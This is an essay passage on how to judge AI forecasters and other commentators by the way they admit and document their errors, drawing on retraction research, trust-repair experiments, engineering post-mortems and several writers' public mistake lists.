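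Reputation can make the comparison even less fair. *How online misinformation works* (2025) notes that confident statements can raise or lower a speaker's reputation more than hedged ones. In *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025), experts with better reputations demand stronger evidence before endorsing a risky option, if the harm from a failure grows relative to the gain from a success as their reputation improves. If this holds for AI commentators, an eminent one may have a short list of errors partly because he chose not to make some predictions.

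The objection is right about error counts, but readers can allow for difficulty by comparing a forecaster's probabilities with what other informed people expected. Suppose she names ten independent developments that most of them give a 10% chance each, and three occur. Although seven didn't happen, if she gave each one a 30% chance, the results favour her figures over theirs by:

(0.3/0.1)³ × (0.7/0.9)⁷ ≈ 4.6

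If she had given each a 90% chance, the same calculation would favour the others by 6,561 to 1. She deserves credit for seeing possibilities that they underrated, but not for being nearly certain of them. Garfinkel drew this distinction in his reply to Ngo.

Unusual opinions aren't proof of originality either. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) models a judge trying to identify the real expert, and in its single-speaker version, a quack may deliberately contradict what the audience expects. Asking for probabilities in advance helps here too, because a contrarian who is only posing will tend to score worse than the consensus he rejects.

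## What studies show about people who admit errors and about their audiences

Whether an admission is a sign of reliability depends on whether reliable people admit a larger share of their errors than unreliable people do. To measure those shares, researchers would have to list every error that a group of people made, including those nobody mentioned, and then check which ones were admitted. Nobody seems to have done this for AI commentators. The best evidence comes from science, where people who withdraw their work leave a public record. Most of this evidence shows what others thought of a scientist after an admission, not whether the scientist's other work was right.

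### How often scientists keep their doubts private

In *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*, Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues (2021) asked researchers in an anonymous survey whether they had lost confidence in any of their own published findings. Of the 316 who answered, 44% had. Each of them then described the case for which they felt most responsible. Only 17% of these doubts (about 24) were on the public record, mostly in places with no direct link to the original article.

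Among researchers who had lost confidence in one of their findings but hadn't said so publicly, 68% didn't feel sure enough, 46% thought the finding had attracted too little attention to matter, and 33% worried about hurting their co-authors' feelings. Only 24% mentioned how other people would see it. Researchers mainly blamed their loss of confidence on questionable practices, which they cited in 52% of cases. These included analysing the data in several ways and reporting the version that worked.

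The project also invited psychologists to publish signed statements about findings they had stopped believing because of their own mistakes. It received 13, although 38 survey respondents (about 12%) described mistakes that would have qualified. Christopher Chabris, one of the organisers, wrote about a 1992 experiment on 16 chess masters, which seemed to show that the right half of the brain matters more for recognising positions. He and his co-author had tried several rules for discarding odd results and had picked an uncommon one that suited their hypothesis. Readers of the article had almost no chance of discovering this.

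The survey's 44% could be too high, because the organisers recruited through Facebook groups, Twitter and mailing lists, and people troubled by a doubtful finding of their own may have been keener to take part. The 17% is a share of doubts, some of which may be unfounded, rather than of proven errors.

Rohrer and colleagues write that willingness to admit error is "not a reliable indicator" of how often someone errs. This is a reasonable warning against punishing people who come forward, but they didn't test it. They never checked whether the other papers of people who wrote statements held up better or worse than anyone else's. Still, if scientists leave five in six of their doubts unpublished, as the study's figures suggest, a commentator's never having admitted an error is very weak evidence that he has been right.

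### What a retraction does to a reputation

*The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) examined what happens to scientists' earlier work after a journal retracts one of their papers. The study covered 667 retracted papers by 1,737 authors, none of whom had more than one retraction, and 45,039 earlier papers by the same people. It compared each earlier paper with papers from the same field and year that had almost the same number of citations before the retraction.

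When a paper was retracted for an error its authors hadn't reported themselves, citations of each of their earlier papers fell by 4.7% in the first two years and by 12.5% after five years or more. When they had reported the error, citations of their earlier work didn't measurably fall. The retracted paper itself lost more than 80% of its citations whether or not they had reported the error.

This may be a reward for candour, but Lu and colleagues point out that the errors people report themselves may be more innocent. A scientist who accidentally contaminated a sample can tell the journal and keep her job, while one who invented data has good reason to stay quiet. Authors reported only 312 of the 1,423 retractions in the database. If most of those 312 were honest mistakes, colleagues may have been responding to the kind of error rather than to the admission. Citations also reflect other scientists'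 opinions, so the results can't establish that scientists who reported their own errors had done more accurate work before.

Pierre Azoulay, Alessandro Bonatti and Joshua Krieger (2017) studied biomedical researchers and separated retractions for misconduct from those for honest mistakes. After a retraction, citations of an author's earlier papers fell by about 10% on average. When the cause was misconduct, the drop was larger for eminent scientists than for obscure ones, but Azoulay and his colleagues found no such difference for honest mistakes.

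A retraction affects some members of a team more than others. In *The Reverse Matthew Effect*, Jin, Jones and colleagues (2018) found that a retraction did little harm to the earlier work of eminent co-authors. Less eminent co-authors lost a substantial number of citations, especially if they had worked with someone eminent. Famous scientists tend to get most of the credit for joint work, which is known as the "Matthew effect", and they apparently also get less of the blame.

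Colleagues could arrive at this without favouritism. Suppose that a paper with two authors fails only if at least one of them was careless, and that colleagues give a famous author a 2% chance of being careless and an unknown one a 20% chance. The chance that at least one was careless is 1 − (0.98 × 0.80), or 21.6%. Once the paper has failed, the probability that the unknown author was careless rises to 0.20/0.216, or 93%, while the famous author's rises only to 9%. If both authors had been unknown, the figure for each would have been 56%. The reasoning is sound, but if the initial estimates of 2% and 20% are unfair, the result will be too.

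Joint forecasts about AI raise the same problem unless readers know who supplied which part. *AI 2027* gives each author's forecasts separately, so readers can tell whose estimate was wrong.

Memon, Makovi and AlShebli (2023), in *Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers*, found that authors often leave scientific publishing after a retraction, particularly the less experienced ones. A study of only the scientists still at work will therefore overrepresent those who were able to continue after their mistake and miss those who left without a chance to rebuild their reputation.

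*Self-correction in science* (2022) reports that retraction cuts a paper's citations by more than half, but that another team's failure to reproduce a result has a much weaker effect, if any. The retraction notice itself therefore seems to matter, and AI commentary has nothing like it. A missed forecast is closer to a failed replication, because no editor attaches a warning to it, so the forecaster may lose little by saying nothing.

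### How people judge someone who admits being wrong

Experiments can isolate the effect of an admission by keeping everything else in the story the same. Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015), in *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, asked 281 published scientists to imagine that an independent laboratory had failed twice to reproduce a finding. In one version, the original scientist then wrote online that the finding appeared to be wrong. In the other, the scientist doubted the new study and still thought the effect was real. Some participants imagined that the finding was their own, and the rest imagined that it was someone else's.

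The participants answered 15 questions on a scale from 1 to 5, where a higher score meant a worse reputation. Those judging somebody else gave an average of 2.09 if the scientist had admitted the error and 2.38 if not. The gap is about half a standard deviation, which psychologists call a medium effect. Most of the gap came from opinions of the disputed finding and of the person as a scientist. Suspicion of the scientist's other work, which matters most to a reader deciding whether to believe the next claim, differed too little between the two groups to rule out chance.

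Participants who imagined the finding was their own expected a worse reputation (2.87) than others would have given them (2.24). They also thought admitting the error would make almost no difference. This may help explain why people avoid admitting errors, though these participants had only briefly imagined a scandal.

Members of the public react in much the same way. In three later experiments, 1,329 Americans read an invented news story about a scientist whose finding had failed to replicate. They rated the scientist as more competent, more honest and better-intentioned when the scientist admitted being wrong than when the scientist refused to or didn't comment. The admission didn't directly raise their trust in science as a whole.

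Being wrong can still harm a person's reputation. *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology* (2022) argues that scientists' fears may be well founded, and cites a survey in which Americans rated the same imaginary researcher before and after a failed replication. Admitting an error does less damage than defending it, but a nervous commentator is often comparing admission with the chance that nobody notices the error.

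It is harder to say whether these audiences respond sensibly, because the stories didn't reveal whether the original finding was true. Replications sometimes fail by bad luck or because the second team made a mistake, and a scientist who rightly defended a real effect would have received the worse ratings. The experiments show that people like it when someone yields to contrary evidence. To test whether people can tell a deserved concession from a needless one, researchers would have to include a version in which the critics are wrong.

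### Honest but less expert

AI commentators are more like experts who write for the public than like laboratory scientists. Friederike Hendriks, Dorothe Kienhues and Rainer Bromme (2016) tested reactions to a scientist's blog. According to the notes in *Rainer Bromme on trust in science*, either the blogger or another expert raises the criticism in experiments of this kind. *No harm in being self-corrective* (Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer, 2021) reports that readers in the 2016 study thought the blogger less expert for admitting an error, but more honest and better-intentioned.

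That pattern makes sense because candour and accuracy are separate qualities. In the experiments with failed replications, ratings of competence also rose, probably because everybody in those stories already knew about the failure, so the admission exposed no new weakness. The blogger's error was also mild, since he had overstated a study's results rather than done the research badly.

These ratings come from a questionnaire that Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme (2015) introduced in *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age*. People rate an expert on scales between opposite words, such as competent and incompetent or honest and dishonest. The questionnaire measures their impression of the expert, so someone who makes a good impression could score very well even if they are always wrong.

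People also think well of those with a reputation for humility, whether or not a particular error is involved. In *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists*, Koetke, Schumann and colleagues (2024) ran five studies with 2,034 participants and published their plans beforehand. People who saw scientists as intellectually humble, or aware of the limits of their knowledge, also trusted them more. This could be because people who like scientists think well of them in every respect, so the team also described individual scientists as more or less humble. Participants trusted the humbler ones more. But results were mixed when scientists tried to convey their own humility, according to Neuroscience News' *Public Trust in Scientists Grows with Intellectual Humility*.

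Being called humble may help a commentator more when other people say it than when he says it himself. That would be a good thing, because anyone can open an article with "I could be wrong about this".

### Promises count for more than confessions

Altenmüller and colleagues compared the effects of admitting an error and promising to do better. Participants read an interview with an invented psychologist, Dr Romberg. He said either that one of his old studies had weaknesses and its results were probably not quite right, or that it had no weaknesses and he stood by it. The interviewer then asked about reforms such as publishing data and registering research plans in advance. Romberg said he would adopt none, some or many of them.

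The table gives the average ratings from 337 people, on scales from 1 to 6.

| What was rated | His view of the old study | No reforms | Some reforms | Many reforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty and good intentions | No weaknesses | 3.44 | 4.65 | 4.84 |
| Honesty and good intentions | Weaknesses | 3.83 | 4.95 | 5.06 |
| Credibility of his future findings | No weaknesses | 2.83 | 4.26 | 4.22 |
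| Credibility of his future findings | Weaknesses | 2.92 | 4.18 | 4.32 |

Admitting weaknesses raised ratings of Romberg's honesty by about 0.3 points and did not improve the credibility of his future work. Promising some reforms raised both by more than a point. Readers are right to care more about what someone will change than about how he describes the past. But these participants had only Romberg's word that he would change, and they did not rate him significantly higher for promising many reforms instead of some. An audience like this would reward a forecaster for announcing "a new approach" even if he didn't say what it was.

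A second study, which brought the total to 702 people, suggested that the benefit of self-criticism came largely from the contrast with a researcher who claimed to have nothing to criticise. The admission itself may have helped only a little, with most of the difference coming from the harm done by the boast.

In the first study, 105 of the 521 people who finished failed basic questions about what Romberg had said, such as whether he had criticised his own study, and Altenmüller and colleagues excluded them. The text was short, and they had agreed to read it. People skimming a long post about AI timelines are unlikely to do better, so many of them will be unsure whether the author admitted anything.

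### Failures of ability and failures of honesty

Research on trust repair suggests that the best response for the accused depends on the accusation. In a 2004 experiment, Peter Kim, Donald Ferrin and colleagues showed participants a video of a job interview with an accountant accused of filing an incorrect tax return. In one version the accountant hadn't known the tax rules well enough, and in another the accountant had broken them on purpose. Apologising restored more trust than denial when the problem was a lack of knowledge, but less when it was dishonesty.

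The usual explanation is that people judge ability and honesty differently. A good accountant can make a mistake, so one error doesn't prove incompetence, and an apology suggests that it won't happen again. But people expect an honest accountant never to cheat, so an apology for cheating mostly confirms that the accountant is dishonest. In a second experiment, when evidence of guilt turned up later, people who had apologised fared better than those who had denied guilt.

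These findings are again about perceptions, and those perceptions give people a bad incentive. Someone who has misled the public does best to call it a mistake of judgement, or to deny it and hope that nobody finds the documents. Readers should therefore check which kind of failure an apology describes. When the Centre for Effective Altruism called some of its own marketing "dishonest", it chose the word that these experiments suggest would harm its reputation most, and it deserves more credit for that than for its entries about poor planning.

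A company's existing reputation also affects whether it benefits from disclosing bad news first. In experiments on consumers, doing so reduced the harm to companies with a poor reputation but made no difference to those with a good one. An AI company that the public already distrusts may therefore have a commercial reason to publish its own failures, though this doesn't make the disclosures false.

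### People without editors or data checks

Scientists admit errors under pressures that most commentators don't face. Two of the psychologists who wrote statements for the Loss-of-Confidence Project, Ben Jones and Lisa DeBruine, had published their data and code with a paper on make-up and hormones. A colleague who wanted to use the files in a workshop noticed a problem with the statistics. Within days they agreed that their main result no longer held and asked the journal to retract the paper. The nearest equivalent in AI forecasting is titotal's critique of the *AI 2027* model, which was possible because the forecasters had published their code. Most predictions about AI are made without code or data and outside journals, and the commentator alone decides whether to mention a failure.

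Politicians work without those checks too, and audiences also seem to reward them for admitting errors. Henderson, Evans and colleagues (2026) ran four studies, with 736 participants in total, using invented stories about politicians who had got a fact wrong. The first study used a fictional Republican or Democrat, and the others used Joe Biden or Donald Trump. Participants tended to see a politician who admitted the error as warmer and more competent than one who refused, whatever their politics. This is mildly encouraging for AI, where readers are also divided into camps, though a factual error is simpler than a failed forecast.

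Audiences may react less favorably to forecasters. Research by Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner during the Covid-19 pandemic suggests that trust in science fell when scientists revised their projections, even though new evidence gave them reason to. Some newspapers similarly reported the *AI 2027* team's later dates as a retreat. If audiences often react this way, forecasters who update their numbers will look less reliable than those who never do.

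The best evidence on actual reliability suggests the opposite. Pavel Atanasov and colleagues (2020) analysed a four-year forecasting tournament with more than 400,000 predictions on almost 500 questions about world politics. They scored forecasters against actual outcomes, so they measured accuracy rather than reputation. The most accurate forecasters changed their probabilities often and by small amounts. Less skilled forecasters tended to reaffirm their first answer, or to make a large change after a long time.

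The result gives readers a reason to prefer a commentator who has made many small, dated revisions to one who is famous for a single dramatic change of mind. It applies imperfectly here, because changing a probability from 40% to 35% isn't an admission of error, and most of the tournament's questions were resolved within months, while some AI forecasts run for decades.

A direct test for AI would not be hard to arrange, because the AI Digest survey already has forecasts with known outcomes. Its organisers could ask respondents to review their own predictions before seeing the scores, and note who mentioned their worst misses without prompting. If those people also made better forecasts the following year, readers would have evidence for trusting them more.

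## Writing an admission that a stranger can check

Suppose a newspaper columnist writes, "I underestimated how fast this would move." To find out what he got wrong, a reader would have to search his old columns for the claim, look up what happened, and guess which of his other opinions he still holds. The columnist could do all this far more easily, because he knows what he wrote and why. If he wants strangers to be able to check his admission, he should give them:

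1. the original claim, quoted and dated;
2. what happened;
3. the size of the miss;
4. the cause, as far as he knows it;
5. which of his conclusions should move, and by how much;
6. which conclusions stand, and why;
7. how he chose the claims he reviewed.

Scientific journals and software companies already have rules for most of this.

### What journals ask for

In its *Retraction Guidelines* (2019), the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) advises editors that a notice withdrawing a paper should identify the paper and link to it, state who is withdrawing it and why, and appear promptly where anyone can read it. But in Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir, complains that some notices give no reason. Readers of such a notice can't tell whether the paper was withdrawn because of a miscalculation or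 fraud.

Journals also distinguish errors that change a paper's conclusions from errors that don't. *Corrections, Expressions of Concern, and Retractions*, the policy of the large scientific publisher PLOS, allows a correction only if the paper's overall results and conclusions still hold, so readers who see a correction know that the main finding stands. COPE advises against retracting part of a paper, because readers would not know which parts they could rely on. Commentators have no such labels, so they have to say which of their conclusions change and which don't. COPE adds that later papers may need correcting if they relied on a retracted one. The columnist should likewise check whether his later columns relied on the mistaken claim.

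A failed forecast isn't always an error in this sense. ICMJE's *Corrections and Version Control*, a standard for medical journals, requires corrections for mistakes that the authors should have recognised at the time, but not for findings that later research supersedes. A forecaster who gave a 20% chance to an event that then happened may have nothing to correct. She should still report the result, or readers will hear only about her successes.

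### What engineers ask for

Software companies write post-mortems to stop failures from happening again, so they pay most attention to causes. Google's *Postmortem Culture* recommends "blameless" post-mortems, which assume that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had. Kitchen Soap's *Learning from Failure at Etsy* explains that Etsy, an online marketplace, adopted the same approach because engineers who expect punishment leave out details their colleagues need. Etsy asks engineers what they did and when, what they saw, and what they expected and assumed, so that others can understand why a bad decision looked reasonable.

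A commentator can explain an error in the same way. "I relied on a 2023 survey and didn't look for a newer one" gives readers something to watch for in his next article, whereas "I was careless" doesn't. The engineers avoid naming culprits because they want to repair a system, but he can't copy them in this because his readers want to know whom to trust.

Google also shows what a bad post-mortem looks like, using a real failure in which faulty automation erased the disks of a whole class of servers worldwide. The only number in the bad version is how long the problem lasted, so readers can't estimate the harm. One of its remedies is to make people "less error-prone", and nobody could check whether that had happened. In the good version, engineers promise specific changes, such as an alert that goes off when more than a set share of machines is out of service. When a similar failure occurred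 three years later, the changes Google had made after the first one greatly reduced the damage.

Google's engineers decide what will trigger a post-mortem before anything goes wrong, and forecasters can likewise decide in advance what would count as an error. A forecast should specify the event, the deadline, the data source, and who will decide if people disagree. It should also specify what happens if the data source fails. Within months of Cotra's forecast, METR's tasks had become too easy to measure the best models. Without such terms, the forecaster ends up interpreting the forecast after seeing the result, as Cotra did when she decided that AI had beaten her mathematics forecast "in spirit".

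### The columnist tries again

Suppose the columnist made his forecast in January 2026 and is writing his admission that March. His forecast and record are invented, but the METR figures are real.

| Item | What he could write | What could mislead readers if he left it out |
|---|---|---|
| Original claim | "On 12 January I wrote that AI would manage a full day's programming in about 2028, and gave it a 10% chance this year. I didn't define this, but I meant eight-hour tasks, done correctly half the time." | They may imagine a milder or bolder claim |
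| Outcome | "METR's estimate for a model released in February is about 12 hours, though the true figure could be anywhere from 5 to 66." | They can't tell whether AI reached the level or only came closer |
| Size | "I was probably about two years too slow. If the estimate holds, my Brier score is 0.81, and answering 50% would have scored 0.25." | A miss of two months and a miss of two years sound the same |
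| Cause | "I asked three programmers what AI could do for them and never looked at the trend. The best model could already manage five hours. Even if that doubled only every seven months, it would pass eight hours in early June." | They can't tell bad luck from a bad method that he will use again |
| What moves | "I now give a 50% chance, up from 2%, that AI will manage a month's programming, about 170 hours, by the end of 2027." | He gets credit for candour without giving anything up |
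| What stands | "I still think companies will need people to decide what to build. METR's tasks come with clear instructions, so my error doesn't bear on that." | Critics may treat his whole argument as withdrawn |
| Sample | "I reread all my columns on AI since January 2024. Of 31 predictions that should be settled by now, 19 came true, seven failed and five were too vague to grade. Five of the seven failures were too slow." | This miss could be his only one or the mildest of many |

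Readers can now check his forecast. Going from 12 hours to 170 takes about 3.8 doublings, which is 15 months if the horizon doubles every four months and 27 months if it doubles every seven. That gives a date between May 2027 and May 2028, so a 50% chance by the end of 2027 is reasonable. Readers can also object to his definition. He admits that he supplied it afterwards, and someone who reads "manage" as "do reliably" would say that AI hasn't managed it yet.

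His new version is much longer than one sentence. If his newspaper won't print it all, he can put the claim, the result and the size of the miss in the column and link to the rest.

### Scott Alexander's list

Some writers keep a running list of their errors, as some organisations do. The *Mistakes* page of Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, has 57 numbered entries, starting in 2013 on his previous blog. He keeps it partly to help anyone "trying to assess my credibility later". He lists an error only if he was fundamentally wrong about a major part of a post and someone convinced him of it. Readers and critics find many of the errors, and he often names the people who found them.

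Alexander leaves small slips, mistakes in his collections of links, and failed predictions off his list, though several entries do correct links. Because he leaves out failed predictions, the list is of little use to someone who wants to know how well he forecasts AI. Only three entries touch on AI. In one he withdraws his early claim to have won the bet on image generators. Another is about a calculation that assumed computer chips would keep improving at their old rate for 50 years, and the third is about an April Fools' joke.

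His four earliest entries are good models because each one states what the mistake did to his conclusion. One correction reversed his conclusion that crime had not risen since Victorian times, after a critic pointed out that better medicine now saves many people who would once have been murder victims. Another correction weakened his conclusion, and a third strengthened it. The fourth was to a post that only asked a question, so there was no conclusion to change. His later entries do this less consistently.

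A 2021 entry shows why an admission should state the size of the error beside the conclusion. Alexander had written that thousands of babies died because the US Food and Drug Administration took about 20 years to approve a nutritional fluid. He corrected this to "probably at least a few dozen" deaths and about five years, but still called the delay outrageous. Some readers thought he had conceded too little, and he records their objection and says he disagrees. He argues that the agency followed its procedures and that the procedures themselves are bad. That argument could hold even with far fewer deaths, though the lower figure makes the case less urgent. Readers can judge this for themselves because he gives both sets of numbers.

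The list also includes a correction that he later withdrew. In 2022 he apologised for misdescribing a politician's policies. A year later he read the politician's book and decided that his description had been right. He left the apology up and added a note below it saying so.

In November 2025, the newest entry was almost two years old. He may have made no serious mistakes since then, or he may have stopped adding them to the list. Readers could tell which more easily if he noted when he last reviewed it.

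### Lists that explain causes

Luu (2021), who checked Ed Zitron's predictions, sorts his own "fairly serious" errors by cause, with headings such as "Naivete" and "Insufficient verification of information". In a post on futurists' predictions, he misread an analysis by nostalgebraist, a critic of Bio Anchors. He remembers being unsure what the analysis meant. He could have repeated the calculation, but he was making last-minute changes and wanted to publish right away. His conclusion stood because his broader argument didn't depend on the exact numbers, but he still calls it a very bad habit to publish something so uncertain without telling readers.

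Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher who blogs as TurnTrout, modelled his page on Alexander's. A January 2025 entry discusses *steering vectors*, numbers researchers add to a model's internal calculations to push its answers in some direction. Turner had expected them to make models more truthful in general. They raised scores on a truthfulness test by more than 10% with early versions of two Google models, but with newer versions they did no better than written instructions. He lost a bet, conceded that Ryan Greenblatt had been "more right", and counted the result as slight evidence against his theory of how models work. He doesn't give the terms of the bet or his initial probability, so readers can't tell how overoptimistic he was.

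Turner's entry on the 2024 US presidential election shows how explaining one error can expose another. His confidence in a Democratic win had reached 80%, partly because turnout was high and he thought high turnout favoured Democrats. When he looked for a source to support this, he found hardly any connection.

### Reviewing everything

A full review of someone's predictions can show how often they are right, which a list of mistakes can't do because it leaves out the claims that came true. Miessler (2026), in *Everything I've Said About AI Since 2016*, went through ten years of his predictions after someone accused him of having said in 2023 that AGI was six months away. He found no such claim. He put 45 predictions on a scorecard and marked 16 as "held up" and 17 as "tracking", meaning on course. Only one was "overstated" and one a "timeline miss". He warns that choosing the predictions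 and grading them himself both inflate the score.

He quotes and dates most of his predictions, so readers can check his grades. In December 2022 he wrote that about 80% of most knowledge work was "about to get replaced". He marks this as "held up", partly because 75% of knowledge workers now use AI, but using a tool is different from losing a job to it. In November 2023 he gave AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2025 and a 90% chance by 2028. In January 2026 he graded both forecasts together as "in progress", although the first date had passed. If AGI had not arrived by that date, the 60% forecast has a Brier score of 0.36. He also mentions that he originally expected AI to replace manual workers before artists. That prediction was wrong, but it isn't on the scorecard.

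Rohit Krishnan's review of his own essays, on the blog Strange Loop Canon, is harder to check. He writes that he was right about the rise of open-source AI, for example, but doesn't quote what he said or give the date. He does admit that he made few easily graded predictions, such as when AI would win a mathematics Olympiad medal. His main error was expecting people to adopt AI faster than they did, because the people around him had taken it up so quickly. Miessler reports much the same error, so it may be worth looking for in other enthusiasts' forecasts.

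### What it costs

Checking old claims takes time. Google accepts this but limits the work by writing post-mortems only for significant failures, and Luu leaves out typos because listing them would be too much work. AI has made the search much faster. Miessler's AI assistant searched more than 3,000 blog posts and 500 newsletters, gathered evidence and drafted most of the assessments in about 20 minutes of computing time. A person still has to check the grades, as Cotra found when an AI model wrongly counted her four-minute video as done.

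Opponents can also quote an admission against its author. Turner wrote that he had been "wrong to be excited about this particular research direction", and a hostile reader could stop quoting after "excited". Putting the limits of the error at the start of the sentence helps prevent this. "My January forecast for eight-hour programming tasks was about two years too slow" is harder to misuse than "I was completely wrong". COPE asks for objective, factual language in retraction notices, and such language also protects commentators, since critics like to quote dramatic self-criticism.

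The most unfair drawback of documenting errors is that people who do it can look worse than people who don't. Suppose two columnists each make 100 checkable claims and get 20 wrong. One publishes 18 of her errors and the other publishes two of his. A reader who counts admissions will think that she is wrong nine times as often. Google warns its managers not to stigmatise teams that write many post-mortems, because people would then hide problems. A columnist can't instruct her readers in this way, but she can publish her total number of claims beside the number of errors, though she can't make her rival do the same. A reader who wants a fair comparison could pick 20 old claims at random from each columnist and grade all 40 by the same rules. The reader should expect to find about four errors for each.
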